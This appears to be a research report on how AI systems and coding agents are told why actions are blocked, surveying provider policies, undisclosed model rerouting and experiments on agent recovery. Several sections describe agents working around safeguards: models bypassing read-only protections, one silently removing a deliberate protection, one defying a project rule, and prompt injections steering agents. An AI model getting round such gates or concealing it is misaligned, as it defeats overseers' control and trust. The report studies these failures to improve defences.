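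Microsoft's filters on Azure rate text as safe, low, medium or high in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The structured part of an error can include these ratings, which are more informative than a category alone but too coarse to guide an attacker word by word.

OpenAI's API can return the error code *cyber_policy*. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, this can mean that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to a model because of suspicious activity. For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious. A developer at one of these organisations can't tell from the code alone whether they need to rewrite one prompt or ask for the whole company's access back.

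An accurate category can also mislead the user about what triggered the filter. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. If exploit code on a web page in the search results triggers a filter, a user who sees only "cyber" may keep rewording a harmless question.

### Lists of recent denials

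Coding agents give their users more detail. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code shows a short notice naming the rule in square brackets, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". According to Anthropic, the user can find the blocked command or web address in a list called Recently denied, and can print the full text of the rule with a separate command. Most people will need only the short notice, but someone who suspects a mistake can check the rest.

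The user can mark a blocked action for retry in the same list, and Claude Code then notifies the model that it may try again. The list omits actions that Claude Code blocked because the classifier failed to return a verdict, which appear in the conversation with different wording. The distinction matters because changing the rules won't fix a classifier failure, but an operator who counts blocks from the list alone will undercount them.

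OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable gate: a second agent reviews actions that would cross the limits of the first agent's protected workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a list of up to ten recent denials per conversation. The user can approve one of them for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy, so anyone can read the rules behind a denial. Like Claude Code, Codex passes the reason for a block to the agent.

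Ten denials are enough for a user who wants to know what just happened, but an administrator looking for a pattern across a month needs more. OpenAI suggests that administrators have Codex analyse the saved transcripts of past reviews to find such patterns.

### Turning a repeated false positive into a rule

Claude Code's list of trusted destinations initially contains only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories linked to that folder. An administrator who repeatedly sees the company's own storage address in denials can add it to the list, then run a command to confirm that the change took effect.

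Anthropic recommends adding a destination to the trusted list if the agent needs it throughout its work, and writing an *allow rule* to make an exception for a routine command that the classifier keeps stopping. For a one-off action, the user can tell the agent that they want it done and let the agent try again. Administrators write the entries in ordinary English, and another command has an AI model check them for ambiguity.

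A user's approval can override some rules but not others. A *soft denial* stops a risky action unless an allow rule covers it or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, Claude may overwrite a repository's history if the user asks for that specifically, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". A *hard denial* applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and administrators can add others. A good notice would therefore make clear which type applied, because asking a user to confirm an action is pointless if the classifier will block it anyway.

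Even a hard denial applies only in auto mode, and Anthropic notes that the user can leave that mode or run the command themselves. For actions that must never run, administrators need a separate permission rule that blocks them before they reach the classifier.

A developer's personal allow rule can override an organisation's soft denial. An administrator who writes a new list of soft denials but forgets the word that brings in the defaults will unintentionally remove all the built-in ones, including those on overwriting history and releasing software to customers. The classifier ignores auto mode settings stored inside a project, so that a malicious repository cannot approve its own actions.

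Users can't always tell from a rule's name why it was wrongly applied. The classifier generally reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. Suppose an agent checks that a repository is public and then tries to publish some harmless code there. Because the classifier hasn't seen the result of the check, it may treat the repository as private and its contents as confidential. The user can solve the problem by stating in a message that the repository is public, but they would be unlikely to guess this from "[Data Exfiltration]".

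### Whether customers learn that help is being withheld

Customers of a chatbot have no such settings, so they depend on the company's disclosure policy. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A business that builds a product on Claude can't turn this off. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it is the best it can do. That rules out the hidden form of partial compliance that participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has listed honesty and transparency among its five main values since a revision in October 2026.

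Both documents are about how a model should behave. Filters that stop a request before the model reads it, and routers that send it to another model, instead do what the company programmed them to do. The best-documented cases of undisclosed limits involve systems like these filters and routers.

In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending some messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. After complaints, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch. Without notice, users may have no reason to ask, so an answer given only on request is of little use to them. Paying subscribers objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another, and they could not turn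 the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

OpenAI considered its new model GPT-5.3-Codex unusually capable at hacking, so it rerouted risky-looking requests to the older GPT-5.2. On 12 February 2026, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found the older model's name in the response. The user described this in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News.

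Four days later, OpenAI's *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) changed the program to compare the model that answered with the one the user had requested. If the two differ because of a cyber safety check, the user gets a warning with directions for verifying their identity. The response already contained the model's name, so the program only had to display it. OpenAI promised the same notice in all versions of Codex within days and asked users to report mistaken switches.

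In June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced AI models less effective without telling users. It openly passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the hidden limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

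Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Secrecy might well have made the limit harder to get round, since a competitor who doesn't know an answer has been weakened won't try to reword the question. But the 0.03% figure understates the harm to honest users. A researcher who got poor advice on training a language model could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had made an ordinary mistake, and so had reason to distrust good answers too. The critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

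The company apologised and reversed the policy within about a day. In a post quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), it announced that flagged requests would visibly move to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and promised users they would "see this every time it happens". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Developers now see these blocks under the frontier_llm category in the table above, which by September Anthropic counted among the categories with few false positives.

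In Claude's apps, a notice now explains each switch, and a label on the response identifies the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to the weaker model. Developers can see which model answered and decide whether to tell their customers, but Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing.

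OpenAI has also moved towards giving users a choice, at least for cyber and biology requests. When it introduced GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a message telling users that a safety check might take longer and offering a faster, less capable model. It promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that button, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT handles emotional conversations.

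### When the problem is the account

Some blocks depend more on a user's history than on the request. After several cyber or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, extra safety checks can temporarily apply to everything the user sends to certain models. A professional network tester might then have to wait for a check on a question about holiday dates. When content is blocked, OpenAI advises users to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail, which is sensible if the wording was the problem but won't lift a check on the account.

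OpenAI has shortened its description of these checks. An earlier version of the help page quoted the messages that users might see and explained that checks could apply to a whole account. The later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits both but keeps the reassurance that a notice doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, suspicious activity by one user can cause the whole organisation to lose access to a model, including users who did nothing suspicious. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that user, after human review and warnings. Businesses with many customers therefore have a strong reason to supply identifiers in advance.

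People who do legitimate but risky-looking work can apply for *verified access*, which loosens some restrictions for approved users. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. The provider can't tell which from the request alone, however it is worded, but knowing who is asking helps. For Codex, individuals can verify their identity online and businesses can apply for a whole team. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences organisations.

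OpenAI ties approval to a particular person or service, workspace, product and model, and warns that it doesn't remove all refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 is not currently part of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, so a security firm approved for an older model may still meet the usual blocks on the newer one. The Hacker News user who found the switch to GPT-5.2 in their logs later wrote that it had happened again after they verified their identity. OpenAI now has a troubleshooting page for approved users who get unexpected safety messages.

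Verification is also a burden for users the filter has misjudged. A hobbyist wrongly flagged once may not want to hand over identity documents to regain a service they have already paid for. In February, OpenAI acknowledged that its programme might not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases, but it still checked whole accounts with GPT-5.6.

The appeal routes offer less than the Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. A developer who loses access to one of OpenAI's cyber-restricted models can contact support if they need it restored before a seven-day period ends. The instructions include no deadline for a reply and no promise of reasons. For repeated blocks on harmless requests, the company asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. Clicking the thumbs-down button may help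 OpenAI improve its filters but doesn't immediately lift a restriction on the account.

People may complete an appeal and still not know what to avoid. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes building a tool to export customer records from their own company's software. Their appeal was over, and they wanted to know how to do ordinary work without setting off the automated system again. This is one person's account, and bulk export of customer records resembles data theft, but a specific reason would have answered their question.

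### How many explanations can an operator read?

Operators could read every reason in their logs or approve each action themselves, but Anthropic's August 2026 study suggests that they would soon stop paying attention. Most of the study's paid testers approved a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about dangerous commands.

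The published totals show how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and would still have let 110 dangerous commands through.

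Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who get many routine requests begin to approve them without reading. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers failed to stop most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their own work.

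Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify making that product the default. The testers had little at stake, which probably made human review look worse than it would be on a programmer's own computer. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have favored the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real oversteps. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that people would probably still do worse than the classifier under fairer conditions, though perhaps by much less.

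Data from ordinary use suggests the same. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Plans are rarer and cover more, so people may read them more carefully. They may also reject a safe plan because they want something else. Frequent requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

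The study measured approvals before an action, which is a different task from reading a log of blocked actions. Reading the log is less urgent because the gate has already stopped the actions, so an administrator may find it easier to put off. Volume is a problem in both cases. If a company's agents propose 100,000 harmless actions a day and the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, the log will gain 400 wrongly blocked actions a day. Reading the reasons for those at a minute each would take nearly seven hours, and correct blocks would add to that time.

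Most of that reading would be repetitive. If 300 of the 400 false positives involved the company's own storage and 60 involved its internal source of software packages, two new entries on the trusted list would prevent 360 of them. The administrator could then read the other 40 closely. Software can group the denials this way only if the log records the rule and the destination in a consistent form. Free-text explanations are harder to group, and Anthropic warns developers that the wording of its API explanations can change.

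Grouping can hide a serious case among routine ones. Suppose one of the 300 blocked uploads to company storage contained customers' passwords. An administrator who read two typical examples and then marked the storage as trusted would miss it. Claude Code has separate rules on secrets that should still apply to a trusted destination, but not every gate has such rules. To find out how many log entries its staff can usefully read, an operator could plant a few serious denials in logs of 20, 100 and 400 entries and count how many the staff notice.

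## Experiments that tell an AI agent why it was blocked

An AI agent reads every denial it gets, while an administrator may never open a log of hundreds of blocks. In experiments that vary the content of the denial message, agents usually recover more often when it includes something they can act on, but the gains range from none to very large.

### A gate with written rules

Sankar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of denials with and without reasons. Their gate, LeanGuard, checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. A call goes through only if a rule permits that kind of action, the call meets every requirement that applies, and no rule forbids it. A requirement can refer to earlier events. For example, a retail agent must look up an order's status before changing the order. If the gate lacks the data to check a rule,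 it blocks the call. The researchers proved that the program enforces the rules as written, but the proof can't show that the rules match the business's policy.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each attempted 278 customer-service tasks under three conditions: no gate, a gate that returned bare denials, and a gate that returned the failed rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Another model played the customer.

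| | No gate | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations flagged for breaking policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the gate then allowed the reissued call. For example, an agent whose exchange is blocked might ask the customer to confirm, propose the exchange again and have it allowed. Agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions when given reasons, compared with 5.5% without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

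Agents also made the same call and were blocked again less often after a denial with a reason (22% of the time) than after a bare one (30%). This explains only part of the fall in blocked calls. If agents given reasons had repeated each denied action as often as the others did, they would have had about 834 blocked calls instead of 719. The rest of the fall came from agents proposing fewer actions that the gate would deny. For example, an agent that learns from one denial that it needs the customer's confirmation may ask for it before the next change.

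The effect of reasons on completed tasks is less certain. Agents completed significantly fewer tasks with bare denials than with no gate, but not significantly fewer when the denials included reasons. This doesn't establish that reasons offset the gate's effect on completion, because the difference between the two messages, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with reasons, could be due to chance. The difference is about 28 tasks out of 1,390. Even if each of the 14 extra recoveries had led to a completed task, they would account for only half of it.

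Four of the five models completed more tasks when denials came with reasons, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. It completed 43 tasks only in the condition without reasons. In 35 of these, its run in the other condition had no denials, so the reasons can't have caused the failure. Each task ran once per condition, and the simulated customer could steer the two runs in different directions from the start. The same randomness could also have raised the other four models' completion rates.

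The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether agents had broken policy, so it graded some of its own work. It flagged 18 activations of phone roaming as violations, although the gate had correctly allowed them because the customer's line was abroad. The difference between 5.6% and 6.5% could again be due to chance. There is no good evidence that reasons led agents to break policy more often, but this measure is too crude to rule it out.

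### Naming what is allowed

LeanGuard's reasoned denial combined a rule with a hint, so the experiment can't show which part helped. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) separated the parts using 50 short text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan and rejected any command the game wouldn't accept. The model had four attempts. In one game, it planned to open a chest that was already open.

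The researchers gave two small models different messages after a failed plan:

| Message | Games won by Qwen (14 billion parameters) | Games won by Llama (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with a list of valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, with a list of valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

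Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of valid commands, and its format hardly mattered. In the runs with the original error, Qwen won 8 games on its first attempt, before it had received any message, and only 6 more after seeing the error. In the runs with labelled fields, it won 9 on its first attempt and 27 more after seeing the message. Extra attempts did not help when Qwen received only the original error. In a subset of 15 games, it won four whether it had four attempts or eight.

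The effect is large, but these games were unusually likely to produce it. Each needed only two correct steps, and a list of up to 12 valid commands may well have included the next one. The games also rejected commands because they were impossible, not because they were forbidden. Listing everything that would work is harmless in a game, but if a bank blocks a transfer, a list of other tools that can move money might help the agent get around the block. The message should offer ways to meet the requirement behind the block, and there may be far fewer of these than ways to get the same outcome.

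Some gates could generate such alternatives themselves. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call and had a program search for a small change that the rules would allow. The program succeeded in 88 cases, typically within a few milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

The agents never saw these suggestions, because the search took place afterwards. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the same change on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed only 7 of the other 66. This is some evidence that the suggestions would have been useful, although the tasks where the agent found the change may have been easier. A call that satisfies the rules may also differ from what the customer wants. Someone who asked for a refund to a gift card should be consulted before the agent sends it to their credit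 card.

### Telling an agent to stop

Sometimes there is no permitted alternative. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied how agents respond to failed tool calls. Most such failures are technical faults rather than vetoes, but an agent that lacks permission to read some data is in much the same position as one blocked by a gate. They sorted failures into four kinds and wrote a sentence of guidance for three of them:

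| Kind of failure | Example | Guidance to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required field is empty | Correct the value the error names, then call again |
| Unrecoverable | Access is forbidden | Neither a retry nor a change will help, so tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | None, because the right step depends on the context |

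In a small test, a coding agent using one of two Qwen models had to fetch data from a service, write the results to a file and check them. In one version, the service refused access. In all 12 runs where the agent received guidance for an unrecoverable failure, it made one request to the service, reported the problem and wrote no results file.

Without the guidance, the agent reported the problem in only 7 of 12 runs. In 5 runs it wrote a results file despite having no data, so it must have invented the contents. It also kept making requests, averaging 7.7 per run with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger. For the person relying on the agent, an invented result is much worse than a reported failure, because nothing prompts them to look for another source of the data.

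The test covered only six tasks and one coding agent. The guidance also told the agent what to do, so the result shows that the models followed an instruction, but they may not have drawn the right conclusion from the reason alone. That may be good enough for an operator, who can include both a reason and an instruction in a denial.

But the instruction has to be correct. On a set of unfamiliar tasks, the software that sorted the failures attached the right guidance to 30% of the visible errors, the wrong guidance to 4%, and none to the rest. Even so, the agents' success rate on these errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. A version that received the exact kind of each failure did another 17 to 19 points better. On a second set of tasks, the guidance made no measurable difference. A gate already has a record of which rule it applied, so it doesn't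 need to infer the kind of failure from the wording of an error.

Wrong guidance could do damage. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent told to repeat the call may pay twice. Woo and colleagues did not measure such side effects, but they recommend advising a retry only when the call is safe to repeat.

### Where the message appears

The same words can have different effects depending on where they appear in the conversation. A tool's error normally appears in the tool's output. Woo and colleagues compared this with deleting the failed call and restating the error as a note in the user's message. They tested both placements with and without the guidance, in 720 conversations for each model.

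For five of the six models in the main experiment, adding the note or the guidance alone made the right next step more likely when the agent could still fix the problem. But when the researchers deleted the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. It didn't stop in any of 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again." When the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

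A much larger Llama model had the same weakness. It stopped correctly 95% of the time with the ordinary error, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. Without the two Llama models, the difference between deleting and keeping the call almost disappeared. A developer who tests a denial message on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another, or after an upgrade.

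Putting the message in the user's turn also carries a risk, because models generally give users' instructions more weight than text from tools. An attacker who controls a tool could hide an instruction in its error message and have the system repeat it with the user's authority. A gate can reduce this risk by writing its message in fixed wording and leaving the tool's text where it was.

### Revising a step or refusing the task

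An instruction to stop can mean "don't take this action" or "abandon the whole task". The difference matters most in a *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a hidden order to email out private files, the agent should ignore the order and still write the summary.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around this distinction. A separate model checks each of the agent's plans before the plan runs and chooses *proceed*, *update* or *refuse*. An update comes with a written explanation, and the agent gets up to three chances to revise its plan. After a refusal, the agent declines the request and ends the task.

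The researchers trained the checking model on examples drawn from 5,288 agent runs, and compared it with the same model before training. These are the averages for four agents when the attack was hidden in a tool's output:

| | No check | Untrained checking model | Trained checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 69% | 5% | 8% |
| Agent completed the user's task | 42% | 27% | 73% |
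| Agent refused | 4% | 53% | 16% |

The untrained model could also choose "update", but it mostly ended the task instead. It stopped slightly more attacks but also prevented most of the users' legitimate work. Letting the agent revise is therefore useful only if the gate can distinguish a bad step from a bad request.

The benefit isn't confined to small models, since the four agents included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was smaller for an agent that already resisted attacks. GPT-5.1 completed 70% of the tasks without a check and 73% with the trained check, while successful attacks fell from 27% to 11%. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who could see the feedback and adapt to it might do better.

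Telling a misled agent exactly why it was blocked can also return it to the user's request. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. The list of past transactions contains a note from an attacker, Eve, telling the agent to send her the money. The gate blocks the payment to Eve and warns the agent that the user didn't specify this recipient. The agent then pays Bob. After a bare denial, it would have had to guess whether the problem was the recipient, the amount or the payment tool.

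### When the gate is wrong

No message can help if the gate fails to block the action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks that each had a tempting but unsafe shortcut. In one, the user wanted to clear their YouTube history, and the agent could do so by deleting other browsing history too. A second model checked each action, gave a short reason when it blocked one, and allowed two retries.

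The agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely without the check. With the check, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the system ended the other two after the retries ran out. The feedback turned one unsafe run into a safe one, but the check halted another run that had been safe without it. The weak point was probably the checking model's judgement rather than its explanations. In a separate test, it judged only half of 58 actions from similar tasks correctly.

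Feedback did better when the mistakes were easier to define. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the gate checked for missing arguments, skipped steps and pointless calls, and returned corrections. All six models improved, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and each gained more than it did from general safety instructions given in advance. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 30 of the 151 tasks that failed without the gate succeeded with it, while only 2 of the 429 that succeeded without it failed. If these changes were due to chance, more of the successful tasks would probably have failed. But the researchers didn't test a gate that blocked the same calls without returning corrections, so part of the gain may come from the interruption.

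A gate can also block something it should allow. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, records a draft rule that blocked a shop's agent from using certain tools, including the ones for identifying customers, until it had identified the customer. The system caught the mistake before the rule took effect. Otherwise, the agent could have received an accurate reason, "identify the customer first", and had no way to comply. Only the operator could have fixed the rule, which is a good argument for including the rule's name in the denial so that the agent can report it.

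Another case from *NOMOS* shows why a rule's name alone may not be enough. A customer confirmed a flight booking, but it failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and an automated policy gate blocked it because each confirmation covered only one attempt. The agent told the customer that the gate had blocked the booking, then transferred them to staff with the rule's code, AIR-AUTO-PRE-10. The code was useful to the staff, but the customer could probably have solved the problem by confirming again.

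### The parts of a useful denial

What an agent needs to know depends on what would resolve the block. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 of their denials in this way. The last column below adds the content that would probably help in each case:

| What would resolve the block | Denials | Useful content |
|---|---|---|
| A different tool, from the agent's own set | 534 | Which of its tools are suitable |
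| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | The missing step |
| Different values in the call | 252 | The field at fault and the permitted values |
| Nothing, because the action is already done | 191 | That it is done, so the agent shouldn't repeat it |
| The customer's approval | 185 | The exact action to confirm |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow it | 153 | An instruction to stop and tell the customer |

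In 344 of these cases, about one in five, the agent had nothing to fix, so even a perfect message would not have led to a recovery. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were bad. For these denials, a better measure is whether the agent stops trying and gives the customer an accurate account.

In the earlier example of the blocked bank transfer, the message could tell the agent to ask the customer to confirm this $4,000 payment and to request the ownership check. It could also tell the agent not to split the payment or use another payment tool, and to stop and tell the customer if the check fails. The experiments provide some support for naming the missing requirements and for the instruction to stop, but none tested the warning against splitting the payment or switching tools.

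That warning matters because an agent can use a rule to find a way around it. Suppose a gate blocks any email to an outsider that contains confidential data and was influenced by an untrusted document. An agent that learns this rule might copy the data into a new file and send that instead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that would still block the email, because it tracks which earlier data each action depends on and treats the copy as confidential too. Naming the rule does little to help an agent evade a gate like this, but it would help more if the gate checked only the file's name.

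These experiments mostly counted recoveries, completed tasks and successful attacks. To find out whether reasons encourage workarounds, researchers would have to leave another route open, such as a second payment tool that the gate doesn't monitor. They would then compare how often agents take it after a denial with no reason, a denial with a reason, and a denial with a reason and a warning. Coding agents often have such routes, because a command line offers many ways to do the same thing.

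## Observations of coding agents after a block

Coding agents run into blocks in ordinary work, and the companies that sell them have settled on similar designs, in which a gate stops the action and the agent carries on with the task. Anthropic calls this *deny-and-continue*. The design is spreading beyond programming, since Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. It works badly if the agent treats a block as a fault to fix rather than a decision to respect.

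### What companies tell their agents

Claude originally received a reason for the block along with Anthropic's instruction to look for a safer path. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reason in most sessions is now only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Claude can tell from this that a classifier stopped the action, but not which rule the action broke or what would satisfy that rule.

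However, Claude may already know the rule, because it reads the same project instructions as the classifier, including lines such as "never force push". The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", until the user lifts them. It may stop enforcing a limit if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons, along with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or any indirect route. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. OpenAI deliberately separates these denials from the ordinary errors an agent gets when it hits the limits of its protected workspace, or *sandbox*. If the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

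The coding tool Cursor also gives its agent an explanation when it blocks an action. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the agent can often use the explanation to narrow the action, choose a different tool or skip the risky step. Choosing a different tool respects the block only if the reason for the block was the first tool and not the outcome.

### Limits on repeated attempts

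A gate that makes mistakes becomes less reliable if an agent can keep trying. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real oversteps. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time and within 20 attempts 98% of the time. Repeated attempts tend to resemble one another, so the real risk is probably lower, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

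Claude Code has a limit of three blocks in a row and a limit of 20 in total. An allowed action resets only the first count. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent denied in every sixth review would never reach either of Codex's limits, but Claude Code would hand over to the user at the twentieth block.

Handing over to a person helps only if someone is there and reads the request, and people who have already approved dozens of requests often don't read the next one. Many agents also run unattended, for example overnight. In Anthropic's original design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. Under the current rules described by Anthropic, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This keeps a few false positives from ending a long job, but the limit no longer prevents further attempts.

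### What the companies' figures count

The published figures look comparable but have different denominators:

| Product | Figure | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% blocked | Harmless actions |
| Codex | About 1% denied | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Codex | More than half led to an acceptable solution | Denials |
| Cursor | About 4% blocked | Actions the classifier reviewed |
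| Cursor | About 7% had at least one interruption | Chats in the reviewed mode |

OpenAI's figures come closest to describing what an agent does after a block. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests, so auto-review greatly reduces interruptions.

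Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex finds "an acceptable solution" after more than half of all denials, but they don't define "acceptable". Suppose the reviewer denies a request to install a program from an unfamiliar website. The agent might install an approved version from the company's own library, manage without the program, or get the unfamiliar copy by a route the reviewer doesn't see. It could complete the task in all three cases, but the last would defeat the purpose of the denial. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops agents after repeated denials, partly to discourage such attempts, but it doesn't report how often they occur.

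The figure also combines correct denials with false positives. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones. At the error rates Anthropic measured, the company's gate would block 40 harmless actions and about 17 harmful ones, so seven in ten denials would be mistakes. If the agents finished their tasks after all 40 mistaken denials, the recovery rate would be at least 70%, whatever they did after the other 17.

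Anthropic and Cursor publish even less about recoveries. Anthropic writes that Claude "usually" finds a safer way or asks for permission after a block. Gomes and McPeak claim that the agent can continue more safely in most blocked cases, citing the small share of chats that lead to an interruption. But an agent that quietly worked around a block wouldn't lead to an interruption either.

### A read-only file, with and without a rule

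Looking for another route is often the right response to a technical fault. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. Nobody had forbidden the first upload, so Claude could reasonably look for an alternative, but it should not have chosen a public site. An agent that mistakes a prohibition for a fault may also look for another route.

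Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how agents respond to an unexplained block. They took 100 real coding sessions from public projects and cut each one off partway. One AI model then played the user and wrote the tool results, while the model under test continued the work. The simulated user wanted a feature that required editing a particular file, but the edit failed with a read-only error.

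The three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, each worked around the error in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. A file can be read-only by accident or by design, so these figures don't measure how often the models ignore known prohibitions. The models often described the error as something to clear or fix. In at least one session, though, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that a protection was deliberate, removed it and never told the user.

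The researchers then repeated the test with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer worked around the error in any of their 100 sessions, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100. A count of zero in 100 doesn't rule out a true rate of about 3%, but the fall from about 90 is far too large to be due to chance.

The 13 sessions differ in how clearly the model defied the rule. In one, Kimi K3 called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded it needed to work around it. In another, the model began to override the protection, read the rule again and left the file alone. An operator would want to know how many of the 13 resembled the first example, since a clearer explanation would do little for a model that already understands the rule.

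A judge model couldn't reliably distinguish the continuations from real transcripts, and a human reviewer agreed with the automated verdict in all eight read-only cases that the reviewer could decide. But the tools' results were simulated, the same small DeepSeek model was both the simulated user and the judge, and none of the tested models had written the first part of its session. The rates may differ in the companies' own products.

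The results also depend on the kind of block. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the service rejected the agent's own credentials, and a named colleague's credentials were available nearby. The models used the colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Some agents never came across them, so the test understates how often an agent that found them would use them. Still, a colleague's name is a strong hint that the agent lacks permission, while a read-only error is much more ambiguous.

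### Four coding agents under one rules file

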